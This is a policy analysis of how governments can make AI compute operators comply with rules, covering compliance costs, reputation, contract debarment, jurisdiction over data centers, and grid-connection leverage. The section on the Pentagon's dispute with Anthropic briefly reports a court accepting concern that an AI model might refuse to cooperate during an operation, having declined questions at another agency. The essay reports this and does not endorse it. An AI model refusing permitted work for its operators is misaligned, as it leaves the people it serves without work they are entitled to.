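Small operators don't have to do all the fixed-cost compliance work themselves. Many put their chips in colocation sites, buildings whose owners rent out space, power and cooling to several companies. The owner pays once for guards, locks and a security audit and spreads the cost over all its tenants. Software companies charge per customer for identity checks, and SemiAnalysis gives away a tool that compares a cluster's software with the latest safe versions. If shared services reduced the $4 million fixed cost to $1 million, that cost would be 2.5% of the small operator's revenue instead of 10%.

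This probably works well for physical security, but it works less well for anything that needs judgment inside the company. The provider with the two-year-old software kept its customers apart with a free, publicly documented tool, which it had set up in a way the tool's own instructions advised against. Similarly, about a quarter of Yapp and Fairman's caterers had a written hazard plan, usually with help from an inspector or a consultant, but only half of those had ever reviewed it. They tended to regard the plan as the inspector's responsibility. A neocloud could likewise buy a customer identification policy and never read it.

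### Microsoft's stolen key

Large operators can also fail badly despite having the resources they need. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key, a kind of digital master key, to read email at 22 organizations. One victim was Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department includes BIS.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* in 2024. The intruders used a signing key from 2016 that Microsoft should have retired long before. Microsoft had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the break-in, partly because it had paid extra for detailed logs. The board found that other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked, called the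 intrusion preventable, and said that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

Microsoft had the money and the engineers, so its failure was one of priorities. It had begun a security program in November 2023 and expanded it after the board's report. It told staff to put security ahead of new features, tied part of senior executives' pay to security, and said in September 2024 that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the program. It also gave customers more logs at no extra charge. These are Microsoft's own accounts, and the board had little time to check them before the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

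No small operator could have reassigned 340 engineers, let alone 34,000. But a mistake at a small operator would not have exposed the email of 22 organizations, including several government agencies. A large operator has the resources to comply and to repair its failures, but a regulator still has to check that it is using them.

### Lighter duties for small operators

Governments often respond to fixed costs by asking less of small firms. They can exempt firms below a certain size, give them more time, as US regulators did when they required phone companies to authenticate calls, or add duties as a firm grows. Small US banks were already exempt from some provisions before Congress relaxed the banking rules in 2018, according to Banking Exchange. Siems and Ross suggest going further, with simpler rules, less frequent examinations or full exemptions for small banks that hold plenty of capital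 and could do little harm to consumers. When the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that cloud providers check their customers, it asked for comments on the effect on small businesses, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*.

An exemption gives firms a reason to stay under the threshold, as the Spanish firms did to avoid the special tax unit. Suppose the $4 million duty starts at $40 million of revenue, and an operator keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit. An operator just below the threshold would have to reach $60 million of revenue for the extra profit to cover the duty. If it couldn't expect to grow that much, it would do better to stay small or put its next data center in a separate company.

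Tiers weaken this incentive. If the same $4 million were split into four steps of $1 million, the operator would need only $5 million of extra revenue to cover each step. But the regulator would have to write and explain four sets of duties, and small firms already have trouble understanding one.

Exempting small banks makes sense if each can do only a little damage, but the same reasoning fails for a weakest-link harm, because a customer who wants to avoid checks can go to an exempt operator. If 100 companies shared the last sixth of the world's compute equally, each would have about 33,000 H100-equivalents, which is much less than Google has but more than 40 times the amount in BIS's rule.

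A regulator could base the duty on the size of the customer's order instead of the operator's size, as BIS's limit does. This removes the reward for staying small. But an operator still has to identify its customers to know whether any of them is over the limit, so it still pays the fixed cost of a system for checking them.

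## Reputation and government contracts as things an operator can lose

An operator that breaks a rule can lose more than the fine. Customers may leave and lenders may charge more, which is lost reputation, R, in the compliance model. Governments may also stop buying from it, which is lost government business, G. In the invented example, R and G made up $800 million of the $1 billion that the large operator had at stake. If they are much smaller in reality, a large operator has far less reason to obey.

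### What a reputation is worth

An operator's reputational exposure is what it would lose if the people it deals with treated it differently after learning that it had broken a rule. A large operator seems to have much more to lose. The public knows its name, its share price can fall within minutes, and it has thousands of customers who could leave. Few people have heard of a small operator, and its owner can close the company and reopen under another name with the same chips.

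But a bad reputation only hurts an operator if customers can go elsewhere. A company that has built its software around one hyperscaler's services may take years to move, and few rivals have room for the largest customers. Some neoclouds, though, depend on one or two customers whose departure could ruin them. CoreWeave earned 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft. Such an operator may care very little about its reputation with anyone but its main customer.

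Economists estimate the value of a lost reputation with event studies. They estimate how far a company's share price would have moved with the rest of the market in the days around the first news of an offense, and attribute the remaining change to the news. Suppose a company worth $10 billion falls 5% on a day when the market's movement would predict a 1% fall. The news has cost shareholders about $400 million. If fines, damages and cleanup come to $300 million, the remaining $100 million is what investors expect the company to lose because others trust it less.

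### Accounting fraud and pollution

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers 585 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pursued for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002. Courts and regulators made them pay an average of $23.5 million each. The estimated loss from damaged reputation was more than 7.5 times as large, or over $175 million per company.

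When an accounting fraud is exposed, part of the fall in share price only corrects the earlier inflation, so the three economists separated that part out. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out and about three more. About 36 cents of the extra loss came from legal penalties and the rest from damage to the company's reputation.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found almost no reputational loss when companies broke environmental laws. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, *Do polluting firms pay a reputational price, or just the fine?*, they collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, measured share prices over two days around the first press report, and compared the losses with the fines, which they could document in 148 cases. The companies' market value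 fell by about as much as the legal penalties, and it fell further where the penalty was larger. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the work with newer cases and again found no significant loss of reputation on average.

The usual explanation is that fraud and pollution hurt different people. Investors and lenders rely on a company's accounts, so after a fraud they charge more for their money, and suppliers and customers may wonder what else the company has lied about. People who live downstream of a polluting steel mill mostly don't buy steel, and the mill's customers get the same product as before.

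*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), an earlier version of the pollution research, found that legal penalties had no significant relationship to a company's size. This counts against the suspicion that courts go easy on big companies, but it also means that a typical fine matters much less to a big company than to a small one. Unless its reputation also suffers, a large polluter may have less to lose, relative to its size, than a small one.

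All of these studies cover listed companies, since the method needs a share price. They therefore can't show whether a hyperscaler worries more about its reputation than a privately owned neocloud does.

### Which compute rules customers care about

A breach of a compute rule could resemble accounting fraud or pollution, depending on the rule. If an operator neglects security and a thief copies a customer's model, the victim is a customer, and other customers will worry that the same could happen to them. A large R is plausible here, and would explain why the marketing team at one neocloud objected to what SemiAnalysis had published about the company's security.

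A failure to check customers looks more like pollution. If an operator rents chips to a front company that uses them to plan a cyberattack, the victims are strangers to the operator, and its other customers get the same service at the same price. The operator may still get bad publicity, and in some industries one company's disaster damages all the others, which helps explain why chemical firms wrote a common safety code. But the average environmental violation in the event studies was not a disaster, and the average missing customer record would not be one either.

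For rules on reporting what customers do, R could even be negative. Many customers would rather not have a government know how much compute they use, so an operator known for asking few questions might gain business. Suppose breaking the rule earned the small operator in the earlier example $2 million of extra business, instead of costing it $2 million through lost reputation. It would then obey only if it thought its chance of getting caught was at least one in two, up from one in three.

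Without a reputation to lose, the large operator in the example would still obey a rule if it thought its chance of getting caught was above 6%, compared with 4% when its reputation is also at stake. The $500 million of government contracts would then be most of what it could lose by breaking the rule. Without the contracts either, the threshold would be 20%.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

An operator's staff can put pressure on it that its share price may not reflect. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to store data obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. On August 15, Microsoft (2025) announced that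 an outside law firm would conduct a formal review with help from technical consultants.

Demonstrators gathered at a Microsoft building in Redmond, Washington, that month, and employees and activists criticized the company's role, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report*. On September 25, fifty days after the Guardian's article, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by the unit. The review had found preliminary evidence supporting the press reports, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025).

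Microsoft acted against a government customer even though, going by the pollution studies, it would have lost little by doing nothing, because the people whose calls the unit recorded were not the customers paying for the storage. Microsoft's fame probably contributed, since a story about an unknown data center company would have reached fewer readers and upset fewer employees.

The case has serious weaknesses as a model for enforcing compute rules. Microsoft was enforcing its own terms, which it could have written differently, and no regulator was involved. Microsoft also did not find the problem itself. In May 2025, after an earlier review, it had said it found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. Without the journalists and their sources, the recordings would probably have stayed where they were.

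The customer did not lose much either. According to the Guardian's report, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished in part, the unit seems to have moved the data out of a Microsoft data center in the Netherlands within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft cut it off. Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft also kept supplying other products to Israel's defense ministry. Even with only five hyperscalers, a customer that loses one can go to another unless they all refuse it, which would take a common rule.

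Neoclouds attract protests too. In October 2026, people demonstrated against a CoreWeave site in Kenilworth, New Jersey. *Hyperscalers have got a huge PR problem with data centers* (Pringle, 2026) describes growing public hostility to new data centers. But the public's main complaints are about the environment, electricity bills and living near the buildings. An operator could resolve all of these complaints and still rent chips to anyone who pays.

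### Buying on conditions

A government agency can also write conditions into its contracts without waiting for a new law, though only companies that want the contract have to accept them. Once a company has signed, the government can enforce the conditions, which it can't do with a promise like the voluntary accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

Contract conditions usually apply only to the service the government buys. Amazon and Microsoft run separate cloud regions for US government customers, with stricter controls than the rest of their business. If a contract required identity checks on everyone using the government's region, the operator could comply without checking any commercial customers. A condition covering the whole company would achieve more, but the companies would resist it harder.

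An operator needs a security authorization before it can host federal data. Under FedRAMP, the main civilian program, assessors check a cloud service against a standard list of controls, and other agencies can then rely on the same assessment. The Pentagon has its own levels for more sensitive data, and companies also need a facility clearance for classified projects. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The fixed cost of meeting these requirements keeps small operators out of the government market. Authorization also lets the government reward operators that maintain their controls, since they can sell to many agencies.

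The strongest penalty is debarment, a ban on new federal contracts, usually for up to three years. An agency can debar a company after a conviction, or without one if it has good evidence of a serious violation. The company gets notice and a chance to answer, and other agencies must respect the ban unless they have a compelling reason not to. An agency can also suspend a company during an investigation. Existing contracts can continue. Both measures are meant to protect the government rather than punish the company, so a company that has fired those responsible and fixed its controls can argue that it is fit to keep its contracts.

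A ban can also extend to a new company with similar managers, owners or main employees, to keep banned companies from avoiding it by reopening under other names. This only helps if someone notices the connection, and only against companies that want to sell to the government.

### How much operators earn from governments

No hyperscaler publishes its government revenue, but the Pentagon's main cloud contract gives a sense of the size. The Pentagon awarded it to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022, and it is worth up to a combined $9 billion until the middle of 2028, or about $1.6 billion a year. If Amazon won all of it, the yearly amount would be about 1.5% of its cloud business's 2024 revenue of $108 billion.

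The real shares are probably higher, because intelligence agencies, civilian departments, states and foreign governments also buy cloud services, and Microsoft sells them a lot of office software. US accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue, and count the whole federal government as one customer. Microsoft has reported no such customer in recent years, which puts a rough ceiling of 10% on the federal share of its revenue. Lockheed Martin, by comparison, gets roughly 70% of its sales from the US government.

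Hyperscalers also differ in how much they depend on government contracts. Oracle has sold databases to governments for decades and may depend on them more than the others do. Meta owns more than a tenth of the world's AI compute but earns nearly all its money from advertising, so a ban on federal contracts would cost it almost nothing.

Neoclouds seem to earn very little from governments. They rent most of their chips to AI developers and hyperscalers; CoreWeave, for example, depends on Microsoft. A government can put indirect pressure on some neoclouds by requiring its contractors to use only approved suppliers, but this would not affect a neocloud with no government contractors among its customers.

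Losing even a small share of revenue from government can cost an operator more than complying. Suppose the earlier large operator, with $50 billion of compute revenue, gets 1.5% of it, or $750 million a year, from the federal government at a 30% profit margin. Losing that business for three years would cost it $675 million in profit, compared with $40 million a year to obey the rule. The $500 million in the example is therefore plausible for a company that loses its contracts, but the deterrent also depends on how often that happens.

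### Suppliers the government keeps

Large contractors have rarely lost their contracts, even after committing crimes. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight looked at 43 large federal contractors in *Federal Contractor Misconduct* (2002). Since 1990 they had paid about $3.4 billion in fines, settlements, restitution and cleanup costs, and courts had convicted 16 of them of 28 crimes in total. The government had suspended only one, General Electric's aircraft business, for five days after it pleaded guilty to diverting millions of dollars of military aid.

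A later POGO statement, *Fraud Convictions and Settlements Won't Staunch Flow of Pentagon Contract Dollars*, cites a Defense Department report requested by Senator Bernie Sanders. Since the 2001 fiscal year, the department had awarded nearly $400 billion in further contracts to companies accused of fraud in cases that ended in convictions, civil judgments or settlements, and it had suspended or debarred few of them.

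POGO campaigns for stricter enforcement, and its figures need careful reading. A company with thousands of contracts will have more fraud cases than one with three, and many of the contracts in its $400 billion total had nothing to do with the fraud. Some companies also avoid debarment by agreeing to outside monitoring, which may be better for the government than losing a supplier.

Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999) found in *Defense Procurement Fraud, Penalties, and Contractor Influence* that news of a fraud investigation hurt the share prices of the largest defense contractors less than those of smaller ones. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found in *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting* that agencies kept buying as much as before from companies that whistleblowers had accused of cheating the government, but shifted toward fixed-price contracts, which leave the supplier to bear any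 extra costs.

The compliance model has to multiply G by the chance that the government stops buying. If an operator caught breaking a rule faced the same odds as POGO's convicted contractors, one in 16, G would shrink from $500 million to about $31 million. With its full $300 million of reputation at stake, the operator would still obey if it thought its chance of getting caught was above about 8%. For a rule its customers don't care about, that threshold would rise to about 17%. An operator that expected a 10% chance of getting caught would then obey the security rules and skip the customer checks.

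Excluding a hyperscaler would be especially hard because federal agencies keep their email, records and software on its machines and would have to move them. The government kept buying from Microsoft even after the 2023 intrusion into federal email. Having four large cloud suppliers does give the government some bargaining power, since it can award its next project to a different one without moving anything, which it couldn't do with a single supplier. With a dozen good suppliers it could exclude an offender much more easily, so for this purpose a government benefits from a less concentrated market.

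### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also use its buying power to make a company drop a safety restriction. The clearest example involves Anthropic, a model developer, so it shows how the government uses contracts but not how compute operators respond.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services.

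On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the department would declare it a "supply chain risk", or might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national security needs. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Several agencies cut off access within days.

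The department used two laws on supply chain risk instead of debarment. Both let it exclude a supplier without the usual notice and hearing, so it can act faster against, for example, a foreign company suspected of planting spyware.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The law at issue there concerns sabotage by an adversary, and the court found no sign of that. Anthropic could not alter or switch off its models once the military had them. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior official wrote to the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The court added that the department was free to buy AI from someone else.

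In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, the majority held that this law covers suppliers who mean no harm, while the dissenting judge thought it required malicious intent. The majority accepted the department's concern that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives, pointing to questions Claude had declined to answer at another agency. It also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

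In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

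Losing the contracts did not make Anthropic give way. The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of what the company had agreed to pay for xAI's data centers. Anthropic told the court that the wider exclusion could cost it far more, hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Investors were not put off, and in November the company raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).

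Compute operators have restrictions in their terms too. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that the government could now use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. If so, an operator that cut off services to the Pentagon for violating its terms, as Microsoft did to Unit 8200, might lose its defense contracts. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have more defense business to lose than any neocloud.

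Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings could have had a more direct effect on compute. Anthropic's main compute suppliers in 2025, Amazon and Google, are defense contractors. Read literally, the ban required both to stop serving Anthropic, which could have left one of the leading AI developers without the chips to run its models. Because a few contractors own much of the world's compute, an order to them could do what would otherwise take a new law. The California court found that the statute Hegseth relied on gave him no power to impose such a ban.

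## Facilities that cannot move, and owners and customers that can

The Pentagon's ban on dealings with Anthropic was a serious threat because Amazon and Google have buildings, bank accounts and legal entities in the United States that the government can reach. A data center gives its operator the same kind of fixed presence in the country where it stands. But a regulator also cares about the company that runs the building, the chips inside it and the customer using them, and each may be in a different country.

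### Four locations

The government where a data center stands can send inspectors and cut off the electricity. The government of the country where the operator is legally based can order the operator's managers to hand over records or drop a customer, even if the data center is abroad. The chips are usually in the data center but can be moved, and the United States claims authority over advanced American chips wherever they go. Customers can be in another country, since they need only an internet connection.

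Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over what happens on its soil. Under the nationality principle, it has authority over its own citizens and companies abroad. So several governments can have a valid claim to authority over the same data center. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, point out that actual control also depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

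If an American company rents out chips in Virginia to an American developer, one government can reach everything.

### A Singaporean operator in a Malaysian building

Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud company, was a major buyer of Nvidia chips. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a data center in Johor, according to a New York Times report cited in The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). The building belongs to YTL, a Malaysian company, which said reports that its data centers had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers were "completely untrue". Alibaba denies that its subsidiary diverted restricted chips.

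If the report is right, four governments have some power over the arrangement. The rough division below is based on the two principles and on what each government has done so far.

| Government | Can reach | Cannot easily reach |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | YTL's building and its power supply, the chips while they are there, Speedmatrix | Megaspeed's head office, Alibaba |
| Singapore | Megaspeed, its parent company, Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiary | The chips in Johor |
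| United States | Nvidia and other suppliers, future chips and parts | The building, chips already installed |
| China | Alibaba | The building, the chips, Speedmatrix |

The United States began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and got them, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list a month later, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). American officials worked with Singaporean officials to inspect a site and interview Megaspeed's chief executive.

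In November 2026 the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies. Suppliers now need a license to send them controlled American technology, and the department will normally refuse one. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* explains that the listing does not ban all business with them. The listing makes it harder for Megaspeed to replace or add chips but does not stop it from using the ones it has.

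Malaysia could probably do that, since it has authority over the building, but its government knew less. The trade ministry had no details of data centers' Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Operators had never had to disclose them, and most were bound by confidentiality agreements. A landlord like YTL, which provides space, power and cooling, may not know who uses its tenants' chips. The trade minister said on November 12 that the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. A day later his ministry said it was checking with customs whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips. After the blacklisting, the government decided to advise all data center operators not to host the seven companies.

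The companies' ownership also changed. In 2024 Megaspeed listed MSFusion, another of the blacklisted Malaysian companies, as a wholly owned subsidiary. By 2026 MSFusion's only shareholder was a company in the Cayman Islands, according to the Business Times.

### When two governments give opposite orders

In 2013 American prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. Congress settled the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires companies under US jurisdiction to produce data they control wherever they store it. Under EU data protection law, a foreign court's order alone is not a valid reason to send personal data abroad. An American operator in Frankfurt could therefore receive a US order that it cannot obey without breaking EU law.

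Governments can avoid such conflicts by agreement. The CLOUD Act provides for such agreements, and the United States has them with Britain and Australia. China forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval, and its laws compel Chinese companies to hand over data stored abroad.

A rule on compute records would run into the same problem if an operator kept records in one country about a customer in another. A hyperscaler with data centers in dozens of countries would face many more conflicts than a neocloud with one site. The hyperscaler can afford lawyers to resolve them, but it can also cite one government's law as a reason to disobey another's.

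### Fines larger than a company's assets

Even in its own country, a government may find little to collect from a small operator. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyzes this situation. A company that could cause $100 million of harm, but has only $10 million that a court could take, will treat its possible loss as $10 million and spend too little on preventing the harm.

Suppose an operator can cut the yearly chance of a $100 million theft from 3% to 1% by spending $1 million on security. This prevents $2 million of expected harm a year. An operator that could pay the full damages would save that $2 million, so it buys the security. An operator with only $10 million within a court's reach would save $200,000, so it does not. It would need at least $50 million of reachable assets for the security to pay for itself. In the compliance model, the operator with $10 million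 has a k below 1.

Debt further reduces the assets a regulator can reach, and neoclouds often borrow against their chips. If a company owes $450 million on chips worth $500 million, the lender is paid first, leaving at most $50 million of their value for a regulator. Speedmatrix had pledged its IT equipment and intellectual property to Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, which had provided financing to Megaspeed. If Speedmatrix failed, Apex might have a claim on the equipment ahead of any regulator, even though Apex's owner, Alibaba, is Speedmatrix's reported customer.

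A regulator can also order an operator to shut down. An indebted neocloud may fear this more than a hyperscaler does, because its loan payments would continue while its income stopped. Shavell later examined two other remedies. Governments can require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets, which makes fines collectable but shuts out some small firms that would have done more good than harm. They can also require insurance, which works if the insurer can check how careful the company is and charge accordingly. Otherwise, insurance gives the company even less reason to be careful.

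A large company can shield its other assets from fines by putting each data center in its own subsidiary, since a court that fines the subsidiary can normally take only what the subsidiary owns. EU competition law deals with this by holding parent companies liable for violations by subsidiaries they control, and a rule for compute operators could do the same.

### Bargaining before and after construction

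A government gains power over a company once the company has invested. Before a company opens a mine, it can choose among countries, so governments offer it low taxes and easy terms. Once it has paid for the mine, it can't move it, and the government can raise taxes or rewrite the contract. Raymond Vernon, who studied multinational companies, called this the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971).

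Data centers are only partly immobile, because most of the money goes into chips, which can be moved. Suppose an operator spends $650 million on chips and $350 million on a building and its power supply. Moving the chips abroad would leave them idle for three months, losing $25 million a month in rent. Including the abandoned building and power supply, the operator would lose about $425 million by leaving, so the host government could impose nearly that much in new costs without driving it out. If the operator had instead rented its space and owed $30 million on the rest of the lease, leaving would cost it only $105 million, and the host would have about a quarter as much leverage.

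Vernon thought that companies with fast-changing technology kept their bargaining power with host governments longer than mining companies did. AI chips change fast, and operators replace them every few years. A government that has imposed harsh terms on an operator can't make it install the next generation of chips in the country, and any chips the government seized would need spare parts and software updates from Nvidia.

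### Power connections in Texas and Norway

A government gets another chance to bargain when a project needs electricity. *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* (Jacobs) reports that the Public Utility Commission of Texas asked 377 data center companies about their water and power use, and 28 answered. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the commission and ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, to stop approving data center connections until they had audited the projects. Any project that withheld information would get no connection.

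By early December, 95% of the projects in the audit had answered a survey of more than 250 questions, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The earlier survey covered a somewhat different group, but that hardly explains a rise from 7% to 95%. ERCOT also asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their answers. Getting a grid connection did not depend on agreeing to this, and only six projects had agreed.

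The order covered financing, tax breaks, power, water and noise, as well as each project's ownership and "controlling interests", according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). A compute regulator would want the ownership information too, but the order did not cover customers or what they do with the chips. Texas could collect that information the same way if the legislature gave an agency the power.

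Texas had already tightened its rules for very large electricity users with Senate Bill 6 in 2025. Applicants must prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, and accept disconnection in an emergency (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). They must also disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas, since developers often apply for more sites than they mean to use. By August the queue held requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand.

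A proposed standard contract would let ERCOT and the commission's staff audit large users and, in some circumstances, let ERCOT give their transmission capacity to someone else, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Under a draft rule, a developer that left the queue would pay the utility's costs and get back only 20% of what remained of its deposit, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). This would give Texas some of Vernon's leverage before construction began. Legislators and companies objected, and the commission may soften the rule.

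Some developers could avoid the grid pause, which did not cover sites outside ERCOT's territory, such as El Paso, or projects that generate all their own power. Kern mentions a Chevron plant that will supply Microsoft without using the grid. A small operator is unlikely to build a power plant. In September Abbott also stopped environmental permits for data centers, which affected some projects with their own power, but the state resumed issuing them in mid-November. The first permit after that apparently went to SpaceX, which now owns xAI, for a $24 billion project. At the end of November there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended. The incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised her own moratorium.

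Grid rules of this kind mainly apply to large sites. ERCOT's pause on switching on new data centers covers those of 75 megawatts or more, enough to power about 54,000 H100s at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling. If 100 companies shared the last sixth of the world's compute equally, each would use only about 46 megawatts even with all its chips in one building. A site with 750 H100s, the number in BIS's rule, would use about 1 megawatt.

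In June 2026 Norway's opposition Conservative Party asked the government to consider a national licensing system for large power users, according to The Legal 500's *Data Centres* (2026). The proposal, which is not yet binding, includes auctions for grid access and possibly a duty to reserve some computing power for Norwegian or Nordic users. The auctions would not apply retroactively, so existing data centers would keep their grid access. Europe is short of data centers, so the European Commission proposed zones that same month where they would get permits within 12 months. Operators looking for a site can expect governments to compete for them as well as regulate them.

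### Whether size matters

A small operator can't move its building any more than a hyperscaler can. If a small company owns its only data center, depends on local customers and has its head office nearby, the local government can regulate it more easily than it can regulate Google.

Small operators are harder for regulators to reach when they rent space. Malaysia's trade minister said some companies had rented space in local data centers, imported AI chips and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The government now plans to make data centers disclose their electricity use and how many chips they import. A sudden drop in electricity use could show that chips had left, though power data alone can't show how many chips a building holds. Large companies also rent. Meta will rent its largest planned data center,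 in Louisiana, from a joint venture that is 80% owned by an investment firm's funds.

A large operator can move work to another site without moving the chips. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can copy to another continent in under half an hour. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) lists power, cooling, latency and reliability as limits on moving compute. Latency, the delay before a user gets an answer, matters little for training. The main obstacle is finding a large enough free cluster, and a hyperscaler is more likely to have one than a neocloud with a single site.

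Heim and colleagues apply their proposals to the company rather than the data center, and warn that AI work may move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt the same rules. If Microsoft moved a job from Ireland to Brazil, the Irish regulator could no longer monitor it, but the US government could still ask for the records because Microsoft is an American company. An operator's size therefore helps its home government more than the governments of other countries where it has data centers.

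### Who hosts, operates and supplies the compute

All five hyperscalers are based in the United States. Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 other countries, together worth about $360 billion. US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total value. Companies from the host country accounted for 11% of the value, and Chinese companies for 5%.

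The team combined this with Synergy Research Group's estimate that 54% of the world's data center capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives the US government a possible claim, as host or home country, to about 76% of the total. Synergy counted hyperscale data centers, so its figure misses much of the capacity in smaller ones.

The 76% is a rough estimate. The team found no operator for 36% of the value and counted none of it as American. If US companies ran about three-quarters of that part, as they did of the rest, the total would be closer to 88%. Missing data on Chinese data centers, however, pushes the estimate up. The team used investment as a stand-in for computing power and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building boom.

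The United States also has leverage through the supply of chips. American companies designed the chips in every AI project for which the team could identify them. The United States would keep this leverage even if there were hundreds of operators of many nationalities, provided they kept buying American chips. It would have less jurisdiction over the operators themselves, while the countries hosting the data centers might gain control if local companies took over.

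Many countries have neither the buildings nor the companies. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports a census of public cloud sites with AI chips, which found that a few countries host most of the advanced capacity. The census divided the world into a "Compute North" that can develop AI models, a "Compute South" that can mainly run them, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. People in a Compute Desert country can still rent chips abroad, but their government would have to ask another government or the operator for the records.

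## Banking: a few large banks against many small ones

The United States has had federal bank examiners since the 1860s, and economists have argued for decades over whether a few large banks are easier to supervise than many small ones.

Bank supervisors have two jobs. They try to keep banks solvent, meaning able to pay what they owe, and they check that banks obey rules about how they treat customers and whom they serve. Most research on the number of banks is about solvency. Enforcing rules for compute operators, such as KYC checks, would be more like the second job.

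### Monitoring, complexity and rescue

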